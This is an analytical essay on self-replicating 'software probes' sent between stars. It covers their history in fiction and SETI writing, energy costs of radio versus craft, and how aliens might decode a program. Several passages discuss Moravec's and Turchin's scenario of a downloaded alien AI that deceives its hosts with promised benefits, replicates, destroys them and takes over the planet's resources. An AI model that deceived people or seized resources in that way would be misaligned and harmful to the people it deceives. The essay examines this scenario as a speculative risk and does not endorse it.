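# Self-replicating interstellar software that runs on alien computers: feasibility and risks

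## What a software probe is and where the idea came from

A software probe is a self-replicating computer program that travels between stars and runs on computers built by another civilisation. It would arrive as a radio or laser signal, or in the memory of a small craft, and would then use the equipment there to send copies of itself to other stars. Nobody has observed or built one. The idea first appeared in fiction in the early 1960s, and later in writing on SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mostly by listening for signals), computer science and long-term risks. Software probes have no settled name. George Dyson wrote of digital organisms in Edge's *Interstellar Viruses*. Turchin used the term "SETI-attack", which assumes a hostile sender, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*.

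No one has a software probe to study, so research on them has to rely on physical limits (such as how many bits a transmitter can send across a given number of light years), theorems about computation, analogies (mostly with viruses and malware), and tests in which people play the aliens. The theorems hold on any planet, but only for the idealised machines their proofs assume. The analogy with a virus is weaker than it looks, because a virus and its host cell share a chemistry and a long common history, and the program and its host would share neither. The tests are limited too, because the people decoding a message have the same eyes and brains as the people who designed it, and much the same schooling.

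### Two older kinds of probe

Most discussion of self-replicating probes concerns hardware. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from raw material at its destination. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s but did not himself apply it to spaceflight (Centauri Dreams, *Science Fiction and the Probe*, 2012). In 1980 Robert Freitas published the first quantitative engineering study of such a probe. In his design, the probe delivers a seed factory of about 443 tons, which spends 500 years expanding itself into an industrial complex that can build more probes. Such a craft needs ore, energy and a great deal of machinery, but it does not need its destination to be inhabited.

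The Bracewell probe, which Ronald Bracewell proposed in 1960, is a craft that waits in another planetary system to make contact with a civilisation there. It needs no ore or factory. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, describe it as an intelligent machine that holds a large store of its makers' knowledge and can conduct a sophisticated exchange with aliens it meets. In Freitas's account in *Xenology*, the probe settles into a stable orbit, looks for signs of technology and begins to signal. If it finds no intelligence, it goes dormant and wakes on a schedule to look again. Each probe serves only one planetary system. Hein and Baxter credit Freitas, O'Neill and Jones with versions that also replicate, which requires a factory.

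A software probe needs no factory of its own because it copies itself on computers that others have built. This saves an enormous amount of mass, but the program can't run where there are no computers. Unlike a von Neumann probe, which is well suited to a dead moon, it needs an inhabited planet and must arrive when the inhabitants have computers. Earth is four and a half billion years old and has had stored-program computers only since the late 1940s.

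### The cycle, the carriers and the ways of being run

To reproduce, the program has to get through five stages. It has to travel to its destination, be recognised as a program and deciphered by someone there, be run on a computer, survive on that computer undeleted and uncorrupted until its work is done, and send copies onward. The chance of completing the cycle is the product of the chances of success at each stage. If each stage succeeded one time in ten (a figure chosen only for illustration), one copy in 100,000 would complete the cycle, and the line would die out unless each successful copy sent out at least 100,000 more.

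The host is the civilisation whose computers run the program. The payload is the program and its data, measured in bits, and the carrier is whatever brings the payload across space. A signal is the fastest carrier and needs no vehicle, but it is lost if nobody has a suitable receiver pointing the right way as it passes. A craft is far slower but can wait to be found. Tough proposed looking for such a craft, a small interstellar probe with a highly intelligent computer inside, and called the search promising but neglected. A Bracewell probe becomes the carrier of a software probe if the hosts copy a program out of its memory and run it on their own machines. In a popular survey of probe types, which the Oxford Martin School reproduced on its website, the journalist George Dvorsky warned that the messages aboard a Bracewell probe might be a Trojan horse.

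The program might also come to run in two ways. In a break-in, it exploits a flaw in a host computer and runs without the hosts' decision. The physicist Richard Carrigan feared this when he wrote about signals infecting the computers that search for them. With an invitation, the hosts choose to run the program, whether they know what it is or have been deceived. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) pointed out that a virus has to fit a specific weakness in one computer architecture, so a signal from space that worked as a virus on terrestrial machines would be strong evidence that somebody on Earth had written it. A Trojan horse doesn't have to fit an existing computer, because the message can describe the computer it requires and leave the hosts to provide one.

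### Any computer can imitate any other

Work that Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that a program could run on an alien computer. Turing showed that one machine, given a description of any other computing machine, can do whatever that machine does. Modern general-purpose computers are universal in this sense, so each can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. A program that does this is called an emulator.

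Suppose a simple alien computer has two boxes, A and B, each holding a number. Its instruction set, the list of basic commands it obeys, has four entries: add one to a box, subtract one from a box, go to a given line, and stop if a given box holds zero. Here is a program for it.

1. If A is empty, stop.
2. Take one from A.
3. Add one to B.
4. Go to line 1.

If A starts with 2 and B with 3, the machine stops after nine steps with 5 in B, so the program adds the two numbers. A laptop can reproduce this result without the alien computer. It stores three numbers (the contents of A, the contents of B and the current line) and a table of what the four commands mean, then looks up each line in turn and changes the numbers accordingly. A person with a pencil can do the same, and neither has to know in advance that the program adds.

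The computer scientist McCarthy (1971) wrote in *Possible Forms of Intelligence*, "Any computer can run the programs that any other can run". He was arguing that communication between two computers would be of little use unless they held different data, not proposing to send programs. Turchin's *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search* argues that extraterrestrial computers are compatible at the basic level with any on Earth. It adds that a universal machine can be very simple, with six commands, a tape and a few tens of transistors or logic elements. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, observed that programs reduce to a few basic operations, from which a recipient could build an interpreter for the rest.

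The word "compatible" overstates what Turing's result shows. The result assumes that the imitating machine has the table, but a stranger who picks up a stream of bits would have to guess it unless the sender supplied it in a primer, the part of a message that teaches a stranger how to read the rest. The result also covers only calculation, so an emulated program might compute the best direction in which to point a transmitter but have no transmitter to use.

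### How a description gets copied

For reproduction the basic result is von Neumann's. Hein and Baxter give its starting point in one line:

I_b + M_a → M_b

A universal constructor M_a, given the instructions I_b, builds the machine M_b. Given its own instructions, I_a, it builds a second constructor, but that copy has no instructions and so cannot reproduce. A designer cannot fix this by including the instructions in I_a, because I_a would then have to contain a complete copy of itself, and that copy would have to contain another, without end.

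Von Neumann's way out was to use the same description twice. The constructor reads it as instructions and builds a new machine. A separate copier then duplicates the description symbol by symbol, without interpreting any of it, and passes the duplicate to the new machine, which now has everything its parent had. The trick works in plain English too:

*Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

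Anyone who obeys that line produces the same line again. The quoted words are used twice, once to produce a new command and once as text to copy. Von Neumann worked with an imaginary grid of cells, and Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first complete working version in 1995. Its body had 6,329 cells, its description had 145,315, and making a single copy took about 63 billion steps.

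A von Neumann probe carries a description of itself and all the machinery needed to make copies, while a software probe travels as the description alone. Any computer can easily copy the description, but the host must also supply the constructor, which here means a machine that runs the description and a transmitter or launcher that sends out the copies. Viruses depend on their hosts in the same way, and this is the part of the comparison with viruses that holds.

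### From *A for Andromeda* to *Existence*

The BBC television serial *A for Andromeda* (1961), by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot, already contains most of the idea of a software probe. Astronomers receive a signal that contains the design of a computer and a program to run on it. The scientists build the machine, which works out a genetic code from which they grow a living woman, Andromeda. She and the computer then develop advanced technology for the military. The signal is in effect an invitation to run alien software, with the machine's benefits as bait. Suspicion gives way to greed for those benefits, until the main characters conclude that the machine is hostile and destroy it. The story leaves out the last stage of the cycle, in which copies are sent on to other stars.

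Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, took the idea from Hoyle and seriously proposed it at a Soviet-American conference at Byurakan in Armenia. As Oberhaus (2019) recounts in *Hitting the Books*, the delegates were discussing how aliens could understand a message. An artificial language such as Hans Freudenthal's Lincos was one option, but the recipients would have to learn it first. A Soviet delegate, Kuznetzov, preferred something self-evident, such as a drawing of a cat, with the signal's time, frequency and intensity as the three axes. Minsky replied that "there is one area in which we can send the cat itself", meaning computers. He reasoned that a picture would arrive distorted if the recipients' planet had a different refractive index from Earth's. A distorted circuit diagram would still describe the same circuit, because a computer depends only on how its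 parts are connected. He suggested sending pictures of the design, with Boolean logic diagrams to settle ambiguities, and then a program that could interact with its hosts and learn their language, though he did not suggest that the program should replicate.

Dyson dates Minsky's remark about the cat to 1970. Oberhaus takes it from the conference proceedings, which Sagan (1973) edited as *Communication with extraterrestrial intelligence (CETI)*. The Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory's *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* dates the meeting to 6–11 September 1971, so Dyson's date is a year too early unless Minsky had made the remark before.

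People have since sent a program toward another star, though not in the way Minsky had in mind. The 2003 Cosmic Call, a METI transmission (a message deliberately sent to extraterrestrials), included Ella, a chatbot that plays blackjack and tells jokes. The message should reach the star HIP 4872 in 2036. Ella's makers wrote it in Visual Basic .NET, and Oberhaus notes that any recipients would probably be unable to run it without a primer in that language.

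The roboticist Hans Moravec described the full cycle in *Mind Children* (1988). In Turchin's summary, humans download an artificially intelligent program through SETI because it promises its owner new opportunities. The program deceives them, makes millions of copies of itself, destroys its hosts and uses the planet's resources to send its offspring to other worlds. The only new element compared with Minsky's envoy is reproduction, which makes the program a parasite. Turchin likens its strategy to that of a digger wasp.

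Dyson, a historian of technology, gave a reason to expect software probes to exist. He argued that life elsewhere, if there is any, has had time to take an unfathomable variety of forms, and that the most widespread will be those that best survive the passage of time, adapt to new environments and cross interstellar distances unharmed. Forms that are digital for all or part of their life cycle have a great advantage in crossing those distances, because they can send themselves at the speed of light. Doing so takes so few resources that even an extremely small chance of finding a host is good enough. If such code reached a civilisation with digital computers, such as ours, Dyson thinks people would immediately replicate it widely. Laboratories everywhere would try to decode it, and sooner or later somebody would compile it, deliberately or by accident, into a form that draws on local resources,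 much as a virus obtains privileges inside a cell. On Earth, he adds, those privileges already extend to material technology, human minds and, increasingly, biology.

The argument requires the hosts to have suitable computers. Dyson thinks digital computing, which can translate between sequence and structure, is "as close to a universal common denominator" as life and intelligence on different platforms may be able to get. A sequence is a string of symbols, and a structure is the process or object that the string specifies. Turing showed how strings can direct computations, and von Neumann showed how they can direct construction. Neither result depends on anyone's chemistry, anatomy or language. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, gave a broader reason to expect common ground, arguing that all problem-solvers face the same limits of space, time and materials and so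 will come to think in similar ways. However, he called his arguments "very weak" and assumed that the aliens would have a motive to cooperate.

The trouble is that a common denominator in mathematics need not be one in engineering. That any universal computer can imitate any other does not show that other civilisations build universal computers, and the known sample of civilisations that do has one member. The appeal to selection is also premature. Selection favours good travellers once there is a population of travellers that copy themselves and vary, but Dyson gives no figure for the cost of sending or for the chance of finding a host, so it remains open whether the first digital organism would leave any descendants. (Turchin later tried to model the spread.)

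Dyson had once raised the idea with the physicist Edward Teller, then 91, when they were discussing Enrico Fermi's question of why, if there are aliens, nobody has met them. Dyson said not to look for an intelligible signal, because efficient transmissions look like noise. That is hard to reconcile with the kernel, which somebody has to think worth decoding before any laboratory will work on it. He then suggested, clearly playfully, that digital life might already be here and that von Neumann and his fellow "Martians" had got humanity to build computers as a home for it. Teller advised him to write it up as science fiction.

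David Brin's novel *Existence* (2012) describes something similar, carried by a craft instead of a signal. An astronaut who clears debris from Earth orbit recovers a crystal that holds simulated alien minds. They invite humanity to join them, which means manufacturing more such crystals, with human minds aboard, and launching them toward other stars. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Malware from Space* (2018) recommended the novel for its treatment of the harm that messages from space could do.

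## What it costs to send software between stars

Dyson's argument works only if sending software is cheap. The cost depends on the size of the payload, the distance, and whether a signal or a craft carries it.

### How large the payload would be

Carrigan compared possible messages with familiar stores of information. According to a summary on Centauri Dreams, he put a desktop operating system at about 1 gigabyte (GB), an education through graduate school at 1 to 10 GB, and a lifetime of images, one per minute, at about 1,000 GB. The three billion base pairs of the human genome would fill 0.75 GB at two bits each, but Carrigan estimated their effective information content at only 0.05 GB. The largest message he considered, at about 25 exabytes (25 billion GB), was a record of all the world's stored information, with a profile and the DNA data of every living person.

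Turchin assumed about 1 GB for a seed AI, a small initial program that could supposedly learn and improve itself into a far more capable one. He took the figure from Carrigan as an order-of-magnitude estimate of the size of a human mind. Nobody has built a seed AI, so the figure can only be compared with existing AI models. The largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have about a trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, such a model takes up about 1 terabyte (TB), a thousand times Turchin's figure.

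The size of a trained model may be a poor guide to the size of the payload, though. Much of what a model stores is about human languages and affairs, and most of that would be useless on another planet. The program that trains the model is also far smaller than the model itself. The genome also suggests that a small payload could be enough, since 0.05 GB can apparently specify a brain that learns. But a genome needs a cell and an upbringing, and a training program needs a great deal of data and hardware, so a smaller payload leaves more work to the host. An optimistic guess for the payload is a gigabyte, though a terabyte is more cautious.

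At 100 bits a second, the rate in Turchin's scenario, a gigabyte takes two and a half years to send. Turchin wanted the message to repeat within a year, which is possible for a gigabit, the unit he uses at that point, but not for a gigabyte, which is eight times larger. A terabyte takes about 2,500 years at the same rate, or about three months at a million bits a second.

Slow transmission matters less between stars than on Earth. The engineer David Messerschmitt argued in Centauri Dreams' *Is Energy a Key to Interstellar Communication?* (2013) that transmission time is not critical, because the signal takes so long to arrive anyway. Even one bit per second delivers about 40 megabytes in a decade.

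Messerschmitt also showed how repetition removes errors. Suppose one bit in a thousand arrives wrong. A host who records five copies and takes the majority at each position gets a wrong bit only where at least three copies are wrong, which happens about once in 100 million bits. With seven copies it happens about once in 28 billion. A gigabyte has 8 billion bits, so five copies would leave about 80 errors and seven would probably leave none. Errors matter more in a program than in a picture, because a single wrong bit can stop a program from working. Sending seven copies takes seven times the energy of sending one, though good error-correcting codes can remove as many errors with much less energy.

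### The energy of a radio link

A transmitter that radiates evenly in all directions spreads its power P over a sphere, which at distance d has an area of 4πd². A dish concentrates the power into a beam instead. Its gain, the factor by which it strengthens the signal along the beam, is 4πA₁/λ², where A₁ is the area of the dish and λ is the wavelength. A receiving dish of area A₂ then collects

P × (4πA₁/λ²) × A₂/(4πd²) = P × A₁A₂/(λ²d²)

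The receiver also picks up noise, which engineers express as a temperature T. Claude Shannon's theory of communication sets a minimum for the energy that has to arrive with each bit if the message is to stand out from the noise. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Dividing it by the fraction of the power that arrives gives the energy the sender has to radiate per bit:

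E = kT ln 2 × λ²d²/(A₁A₂)

Sending a gigabyte 10 light-years by radio would take about 28 megawatt-hours under ideal conditions, which would cost about 2,800 dollars at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A terabyte would cost about 2.8 million dollars. These figures assume a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a noise temperature of 10 kelvin, and sending and receiving dishes 100 metres across, about as large as the largest steerable dishes on Earth. On arrival, the beam would be nearly 200 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, and only about one part in 10²³ of its energy would fall on the receiving dish. The receiver needs a minimum of about 10⁻²² joules a bit, so the sender has to radiate about 12 joules a bit, or 10¹¹ joules for a gigabyte. The calculation also assumes ideal coding, perfect dishes and a lossless transmitter, and real equipment would use several times as much energy.

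The energy needed does not depend on the sending rate. Transmitting the gigabyte at a million bits a second would take 12 megawatts for a little over two hours, but the same total energy as a slower transmission. Doubling the distance quadruples the energy, and doubling the diameter of both dishes divides it by sixteen. However, the sender chooses only one of the dishes, and a host with a 10-metre dish would need a signal a hundred times stronger.

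In *Machine Intelligence, the Cost of Interstellar Travel and Fermi Paradox* (1994), the computer scientist Louis Scheffer argued that if machines can be intelligent, and if their computers resemble today's in some very fundamental respects, they can travel by exchanging data, many orders of magnitude more cheaply than by moving matter. His estimate includes the fixed cost of antennas as well as energy. For a single gigabyte, the antennas would certainly cost more than the energy. But Scheffer had in mind a young society that joins an existing galactic civilisation because joining is so cheap, so he assumed a recipient that wants the traffic and has built a good receiver for it. A software probe on its first visit can't count on a willing recipient or a good receiver.

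### A beam against a one-kilogram craft

A 1-kilogram craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, about 4,500 times what the radio link needs to send a gigabyte 10 light-years. The craft coasts once it is moving, so it needs no extra energy to travel farther, while the energy the radio link needs grows with the square of the distance. The two therefore need equal energy at about 67 times the original distance (the square root of 4,500), or roughly 670 light-years, and the radio link needs less at shorter distances.

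That number holds only for one payload and one speed. Extra data adds almost nothing to the craft's energy as long as the memory fits within the kilogram, but each extra bit adds to the energy needed to send the software by radio. Slowing the craft to a thousandth of the speed of light cuts its energy ten-thousandfold.

| Payload | Radio energy at 10 light-years | Radio is cheaper than 1 kg at 0.1 c out to | Radio is cheaper than 1 kg at 0.001 c out to |
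|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 10¹¹ joules | 670 light-years | 7 light-years |
| 1 TB | 10¹⁴ joules | 21 light-years | 0.2 light-years |
| 25 exabytes | 2.5 × 10²¹ joules | less than 0.01 light-years | less than 0.0001 light-years |

The nearest star is a little over 4 light-years away, so sending a terabyte by radio takes less energy than sending it on the fast craft only in the Sun's immediate neighbourhood, and never takes less than the slow craft. But the slow craft needs 10,000 years to cover 10 light-years, while a radio signal needs ten. For a payload this small, a sender who can afford a few million dollars' worth of electricity has little reason to wait that long to save it, unless nobody at the other end can receive the signal yet.

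### When no host exists yet

*Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (Hippke, Leyland and Learned, 2017) compares a signal to a live television broadcast and a craft to a letter in a mailbox. A craft's ability to wait for a recipient matters because most planets, for most of their history, would have no one to receive anything. Senders could easily have been too early to find a recipient, since *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a civilisation travelling continuously at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed.

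A sender has to keep the beam on to be sure of reaching a host that does not exist yet. At 100 bits a second over 10 light-years, the beam draws about 1.2 kilowatts, less than an electric kettle, and takes about 11,000 years to use as much energy as the one-kilogram craft. This break-even time shrinks with the square of the distance, so at 100 light-years it is only about 110 years, less than the craft's travel time of 1,000 years. A beam aimed at Earth from 10 light-years away since the planet formed would have used nearly 2 × 10²⁰ joules. Sending a new craft every million years would have used about a ninetieth of that. For long waits, a craft therefore uses less energy than a beam, if it lasts and someone finds it.

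Sending a craft takes much more than its kinetic energy, starting with the energy lost during launch. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny craft to the nearest stars, proposes using a 100-gigawatt laser to push 1 gram to a fifth of the speed of light. Hippke and colleagues estimate that the push would last about two minutes, so the laser would emit about 12 trillion joules to give the craft 1.8 trillion. Almost 85 per cent of the laser's energy would be lost, in addition to the electricity wasted in making the light. Sunlight could replace the laser, but the craft would travel much more slowly. Greg Matloff, in a 2022 paper summarised on the website Centauri Dreams, thinks an aluminium sail 20 nanometres thick could use a close pass by the Sun to reach about 300 kilometres a second, or one light-year every thousand years.

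A fast craft also has to stop to be of much use for delivering a message, because at a fifth of the speed of light it would cross the distance from Earth to the Sun in about 40 minutes. Hippke and colleagues count the kinetic energy twice to cover braking, which increases the 670 light-years to about 950. They also mention methods that need less energy, such as using a sail to brake against the light of the destination star, which works from a few per cent of the speed of light, or using a giant planet's gravity to capture a slow craft.

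Aiming is more disputed. According to Shostak's *Does ET Use Snail Mail?*, the SETI astronomer Frank Drake thought it excruciatingly hard to put a craft into orbit around a planet 100 light-years away, because the planet's position will have shifted slightly during a journey of 100,000 years. The craft would need sensors, circuits and fuel to correct its course on arrival, all of which add mass. Rose, in *Cosmic Communications*, judged the pull of passing stars on an unguided package relatively unimportant. They discuss different parts of the trip, and a package that comes close enough to the right star may still be far from the right planet.

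Survival looks like less of an obstacle, at least for the data. Hippke and colleagues estimate that at a tenth of the speed of light, dust wears away about 0.1 millimetres of quartz every 3.3 light-years, so a front shield one or two centimetres thick would be enough to reach a nearby star. Shielding against cosmic rays would take several metres of material, and they prefer to let the rays through and repair the damage afterwards. By their estimate, a cubic centimetre of memory takes about 100 million damaging hits a year, each of which displaces fewer than a thousand of its roughly 10²³ atoms. After a million years, about one atom in a million would have been displaced, and error-correcting codes or spare copies could recover most of the information. They expect practical limits beyond that age. Their estimate covers only stored data, and a craft that has to signal to its finders would also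 need electronics and a power supply that still work after all that time.

Radio is far more flexible than spacecraft when there are many targets. A dish that sends a gigabyte in a little over two hours can reach nearly 4,000 stars in a year, while each craft can reach only one. But a host at each star would then have to be listening during a single short transmission. Radio can send to many stars once, or keep sending to one star until a host is listening, at low cost. Sending continuously to many stars multiplies the cost by the number of stars.

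### Why large payloads favour stored matter

The best-known argument for sending matter is in Rose and Wright (2004), *Inscribed matter as an energy-efficient means of communication with an extraterrestrial civilization*. They concluded that sending a message written into some material can take far less energy than sending it by radio, if it doesn't need to arrive quickly. Christopher Rose's slides, *ET Might Write, Not Radiate* (2006), give the energy per bit as ½v²/ρ, where v is the speed and ρ is the number of bits stored in a kilogram. Rose and Wright took ρ to be about 2 × 10²⁴, the density of information in single-stranded RNA. At a thousandth of the speed of light, each bit then takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The radio link worked out above needs 12 joules per bit, about 500 trillion times as much.

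Ratios that large depend on filling the craft with data. At the density of RNA, a gigabyte would weigh about four billionths of a milligram, a speck too small for anyone to shield, steer or find. The craft needs a minimum mass whatever it carries, so its mass per bit is low only when the payload is very large. Rose and Wright recommend inscribed matter for long archival messages and say that small ones would be hard to find among the natural clutter near a recipient. Assuming two dishes the size of the Arecibo telescope, 305 metres across, Rose calculates that matter's advantage over radio is 5 × 10¹⁵ without shielding or other extras, but only 10⁸ with them. For a distance of 10,000 light-years, he estimates that the two methods break even at a message of about 10¹⁴ bits, roughly the written contents of the Library of Congress.

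Rose's threshold is a problem for anyone who wants to send a seed AI by spacecraft. A trillion-parameter model has 8 × 10¹² bits, about a twelfth of the threshold, and Turchin's gigabyte is more than ten thousand times below it. By Rose's figure, both should go by radio, even over 10,000 light-years. The table above is more favorable to craft because it assumes a bare kilogram can make the trip. Rose and Wright also worked through a smaller case, reported in the magazine Astronomy, in which a Voyager-sized probe carries 100 billion bits and the threshold is at 200 light-years. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 10¹⁴ bits at 10,000 light-years. Radio gets worse with distance, so it should lose to craft at smaller payloads there, unless the craft for the longer trip is enormously heavier.

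Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, thought the comparison unfair to radio in other ways. A larger array of dishes could aim its beam at the recipient's inner planetary system alone, which at 100 light-years would cut the energy about a millionfold compared with an Arecibo-sized antenna. A laser could carry 10 gigabits a second over the same distance, enough to send a terabyte in about 13 minutes. It would need ten trillion watts, which is about humanity's current power needs according to *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022). That is 1,000 joules a bit, close to what two 100-metre radio dishes would need at 100 light-years, so the laser sends data faster but saves hardly any energy. Shostak cared about speed, since a library sent by light would arrive in little more than a century, while a craft would take 100,000 years.

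Hippke and colleagues made the comparison more carefully. They assumed a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light and storing 10²³ bits per gram, which they think chemists could achieve with chains of carbon and fluorine atoms. Such a probe would carry about 10¹¹ bits per joule. To match this over 4.2 light-years, an X-ray beam would need a transmitter and a receiver each about a kilometre wide, visible or near-infrared light would need about 10 kilometres, and microwaves about 100. Hippke's earlier *Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (2017) gave 1,000 kilometres for near-infrared light, but the later formula does not support that figure. Researchers are still considering X-ray links, and *X-ray And γ-ray Beam Interstellar Communication And Implications For SETI* (Cowing, 2026) reports simulations of how detectors would respond to them. Signals gain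 most from gravitational lensing, which requires a telescope far from a star, where the star's gravity focuses light. With metre-sized telescopes there, photons carry more bits per joule than a probe at a tenth of light speed over short distances, and the two become equal only at thousands of light-years. But the hosts would have to put a telescope at that focus, and they would be unlikely to do so before they knew there was something to receive.

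Hippke and colleagues conclude that sending data stored in matter is the better choice for more than about 10²³ bits, delivered within centuries. That is some ten billion times the size of a trillion-parameter model. The case for stored matter is strong for a galactic library, but a software probe is much smaller. It could still travel inside a library, as Minsky's envoy might have done, and would then need no transport of its own.

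Other estimates differ widely. Carrigan calculated that radio and matter need about the same energy per bit when the matter moves at 0.00001 of the speed of light, or 3 kilometres a second. Hippke and colleagues put the minimum speed for leaving the solar system at about 20 kilometres a second, so on Carrigan's figure any craft that can leave needs more energy per bit than radio. Robert Freitas's *Interstellar Probes* (1980) called signals and craft energetically indistinguishable for advanced societies, and his *The Case for Interstellar Probes* (1983) gives the calculation. He counted a craft's rest energy, the mc² of its whole mass, as well as its kinetic energy. At a tenth of the speed of light the rest energy is about 200 times the kinetic energy, so including it makes slow travel look wasteful. His best speed was therefore 71 per cent of the speed of light, at which radio is more efficient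 by a factor of 4 to 40 for ordinary signal strengths. A sender who does not have to turn the craft into energy has no reason to count its rest energy, and without it slow craft regain their advantage.

### What a von Neumann probe has to carry

A von Neumann probe would take more energy than any other way of sending a replicator, if it followed Freitas's 1980 design. His 443-ton seed factory, moving at a tenth of the speed of light, would carry 2 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. That is about a third of the energy the world uses in a year, and two billion times what the radio link needs to send a gigabyte 10 light-years. This figure leaves out the starship and its fuel, which Ellery says would make up most of the mass. The fuel would be deuterium and helium-3 for a fusion engine, mined from Jupiter's atmosphere. After landing, the factory would still need 500 years to grow.

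Freitas's design was so heavy because of the equipment it included. Ellery counts thirteen kinds, including power systems, excavators, haulers, chemical processors, a fabrication laboratory, assembly robots, a warehouse, and machines to repair and test the rest. He argues that modern engineering could merge or drop several of them. 3D printing combines fabrication with assembly, a probe that makes parts only when they are needed doesn't need a warehouse, and one that carries no propellant doesn't need tankers. In 2021, Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein proposed giving up full self-replication for now. Their probe would copy about 70 per cent of its own mass and bring microchips and solar cells from home, so it could replicate only until that supply ran out.

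Much smaller probes are possible in theory. Freitas considered one the size of a needle, packed with molecular assemblers, and Ellery mentions a proposal for replicators a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. A one-gram needle would need 4.5 × 10¹¹ joules to reach a tenth of the speed of light, four or five times the energy needed to radio a gigabyte to a star 10 light-years away. Software's energy advantage would therefore shrink from a factor of two billion to four or five, and the needle, unlike software, would not need an inhabited planet. However, nobody knows how to build such an assembler, whereas radio dishes already exist. Software's energy advantage is therefore greatest for a civilisation at roughly Earth's level of technology and may disappear for a much more advanced one.

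Onboard intelligence also makes a craft heavy. Hein and Baxter estimate that even in the 2050s, a spacecraft with computing power similar to a human brain's would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons. An intelligent Bracewell probe would have to carry such a computer, while a software probe needs only a memory.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that with replication, most of the resources for exploration don't have to come from the sender, who supplies only the first generation. A von Neumann probe takes the energy and material for the next generation from unowned asteroids, whereas a software probe depends on its hosts for electricity and a large transmitter.

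## How a stranger could recognise and read a program

The recipient of a program sent by radio has to notice that the signal is artificial, work out how its symbols are arranged, learn what they mean, and realise that some describe a computer and others are a program for it. Someone who found software in a spacecraft's memory would face the same tasks except the first, because the craft itself would show that somebody had made it.

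### Noticing the signal and finding its layout

A sender who wants attention can transmit in a narrow band of frequencies. Zenil, Adams and colleagues point out in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) that pulsars, quasars and interstellar gas don't produce radio signals only a few hertz wide. Busch and Reddick add in *Testing SETI Message Designs* (2009) that the frequency would drift in a regular cycle as the sender's planet rotated and orbited its star. Vidal and colleagues recommend a broader search for anomalies, so that astronomers don't have to guess what a sender would build.

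A signal can be plainly artificial but still unreadable. Compression shortens a message by removing its repetitions and patterns, which a stranger needs to start reading. *Non-Random Data Encodes its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (2024) shows how a sender can add redundancy so that the receiver doesn't mistake noise for a message. Most of a software probe could look like noise, as Dyson expected, but its primer would need redundancy. The sender could compress the rest if the primer explained how to unpack it.

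In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent out 1,679 bits that form a picture when arranged in 73 rows of 23. Both numbers are prime, so a recipient who factored 1,679 would have only two rectangles to try. Zenil and colleagues looked for the width without using that hint, by cutting the stream into rows of many different lengths and estimating the complexity of each resulting picture, meaning the length of the shortest program that could draw it. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so they broke each picture into small blocks and scored each block by how readily small random programs produce it. At the right width the parts of a figure line up from row to row, which makes the picture simpler, and the score dipped at 23. The dip remained when they randomised 3 per cent of the bits but disappeared when they randomised more. Enlarging every pixel to a six-by-six block made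 the method much more tolerant of noise, but it would require sending 36 times as many bits.

Zenil and colleagues call this zero-knowledge communication, but their receiver assumes that the message is compressible, that the sender isn't trying to mislead, and, in this test, that the result is a flat picture. The outcome also depends on how the widths are scored. When Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026) repeated the test in *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, the raw score was lowest at 11 columns, and 23 came first only after they corrected for the shape of the grid. They then calibrated every width against shuffled versions of the message, and 23 stood out so clearly that none of 199 further shuffled messages matched it. A receiver could make that comparison without knowing the correct width, but the researchers already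 knew it when they chose the comparison.

### Turchin's message, step by step

Turchin proposed a message that begins with a beacon, something as conspicuous as a star surrounded by artificial structures, to make astronomers look in its direction. A much weaker transmitter nearby repeats the message itself. First come pictures, sent line by line as in early television, with one marker at the end of each line and another at the end of each frame. Photographs of transistors, capacitors and resistors follow, each beside a symbol. The sender then uses the symbols to draw the blueprint of a very simple computer, and sends the program for it, perhaps on a separate frequency. (Turchin also includes bait to persuade the hosts to run it.)

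The beacon requires only that the hosts practise astronomy, but the pictures require eyes or some other sense that takes in two dimensions. Turchin argues that eyes evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth, so anyone able to build a radio receiver would almost certainly understand flat images. But all those eyes evolved on one planet, and many animals with good eyes cannot interpret drawings. Zenil and colleagues think that the Arecibo picture, which includes a human figure and a telescope, depends almost completely on human visual conventions.

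The photographs are the weakest step, because parts that do the same job need not look alike. Turchin reasons that both sides know radio and must therefore know the same parts. But a 1930 radio used glass valves where later radios used transistors, and the transistors in a modern chip are too small to see with an ordinary microscope. Someone who had never seen a valve could not learn what it does from a photograph of one beside a symbol.

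The sender can make a blueprint without photographs, because a table of inputs and outputs completely describes what a logic gate does. A NAND gate, for example, gives 0 when both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, and an engineer can build any other logic circuit out of NAND gates. *A Tiny Computer* (Thacker, 2007) describes a small programmable machine designed to show school pupils how gates and flip-flops (one-bit memories) make up a computer. The hosts would still have to realise that the tables describe a device.

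Turchin's further claim that the hosts would easily recognise code for a Turing machine, even without a blueprint, seems too confident. Each rule of such a machine has five parts: the current state, the symbol it reads, the symbol it writes, the direction it moves and the next state. The hosts would have to work out which of 120 possible orders the sender used for these parts and how many bits each part takes.

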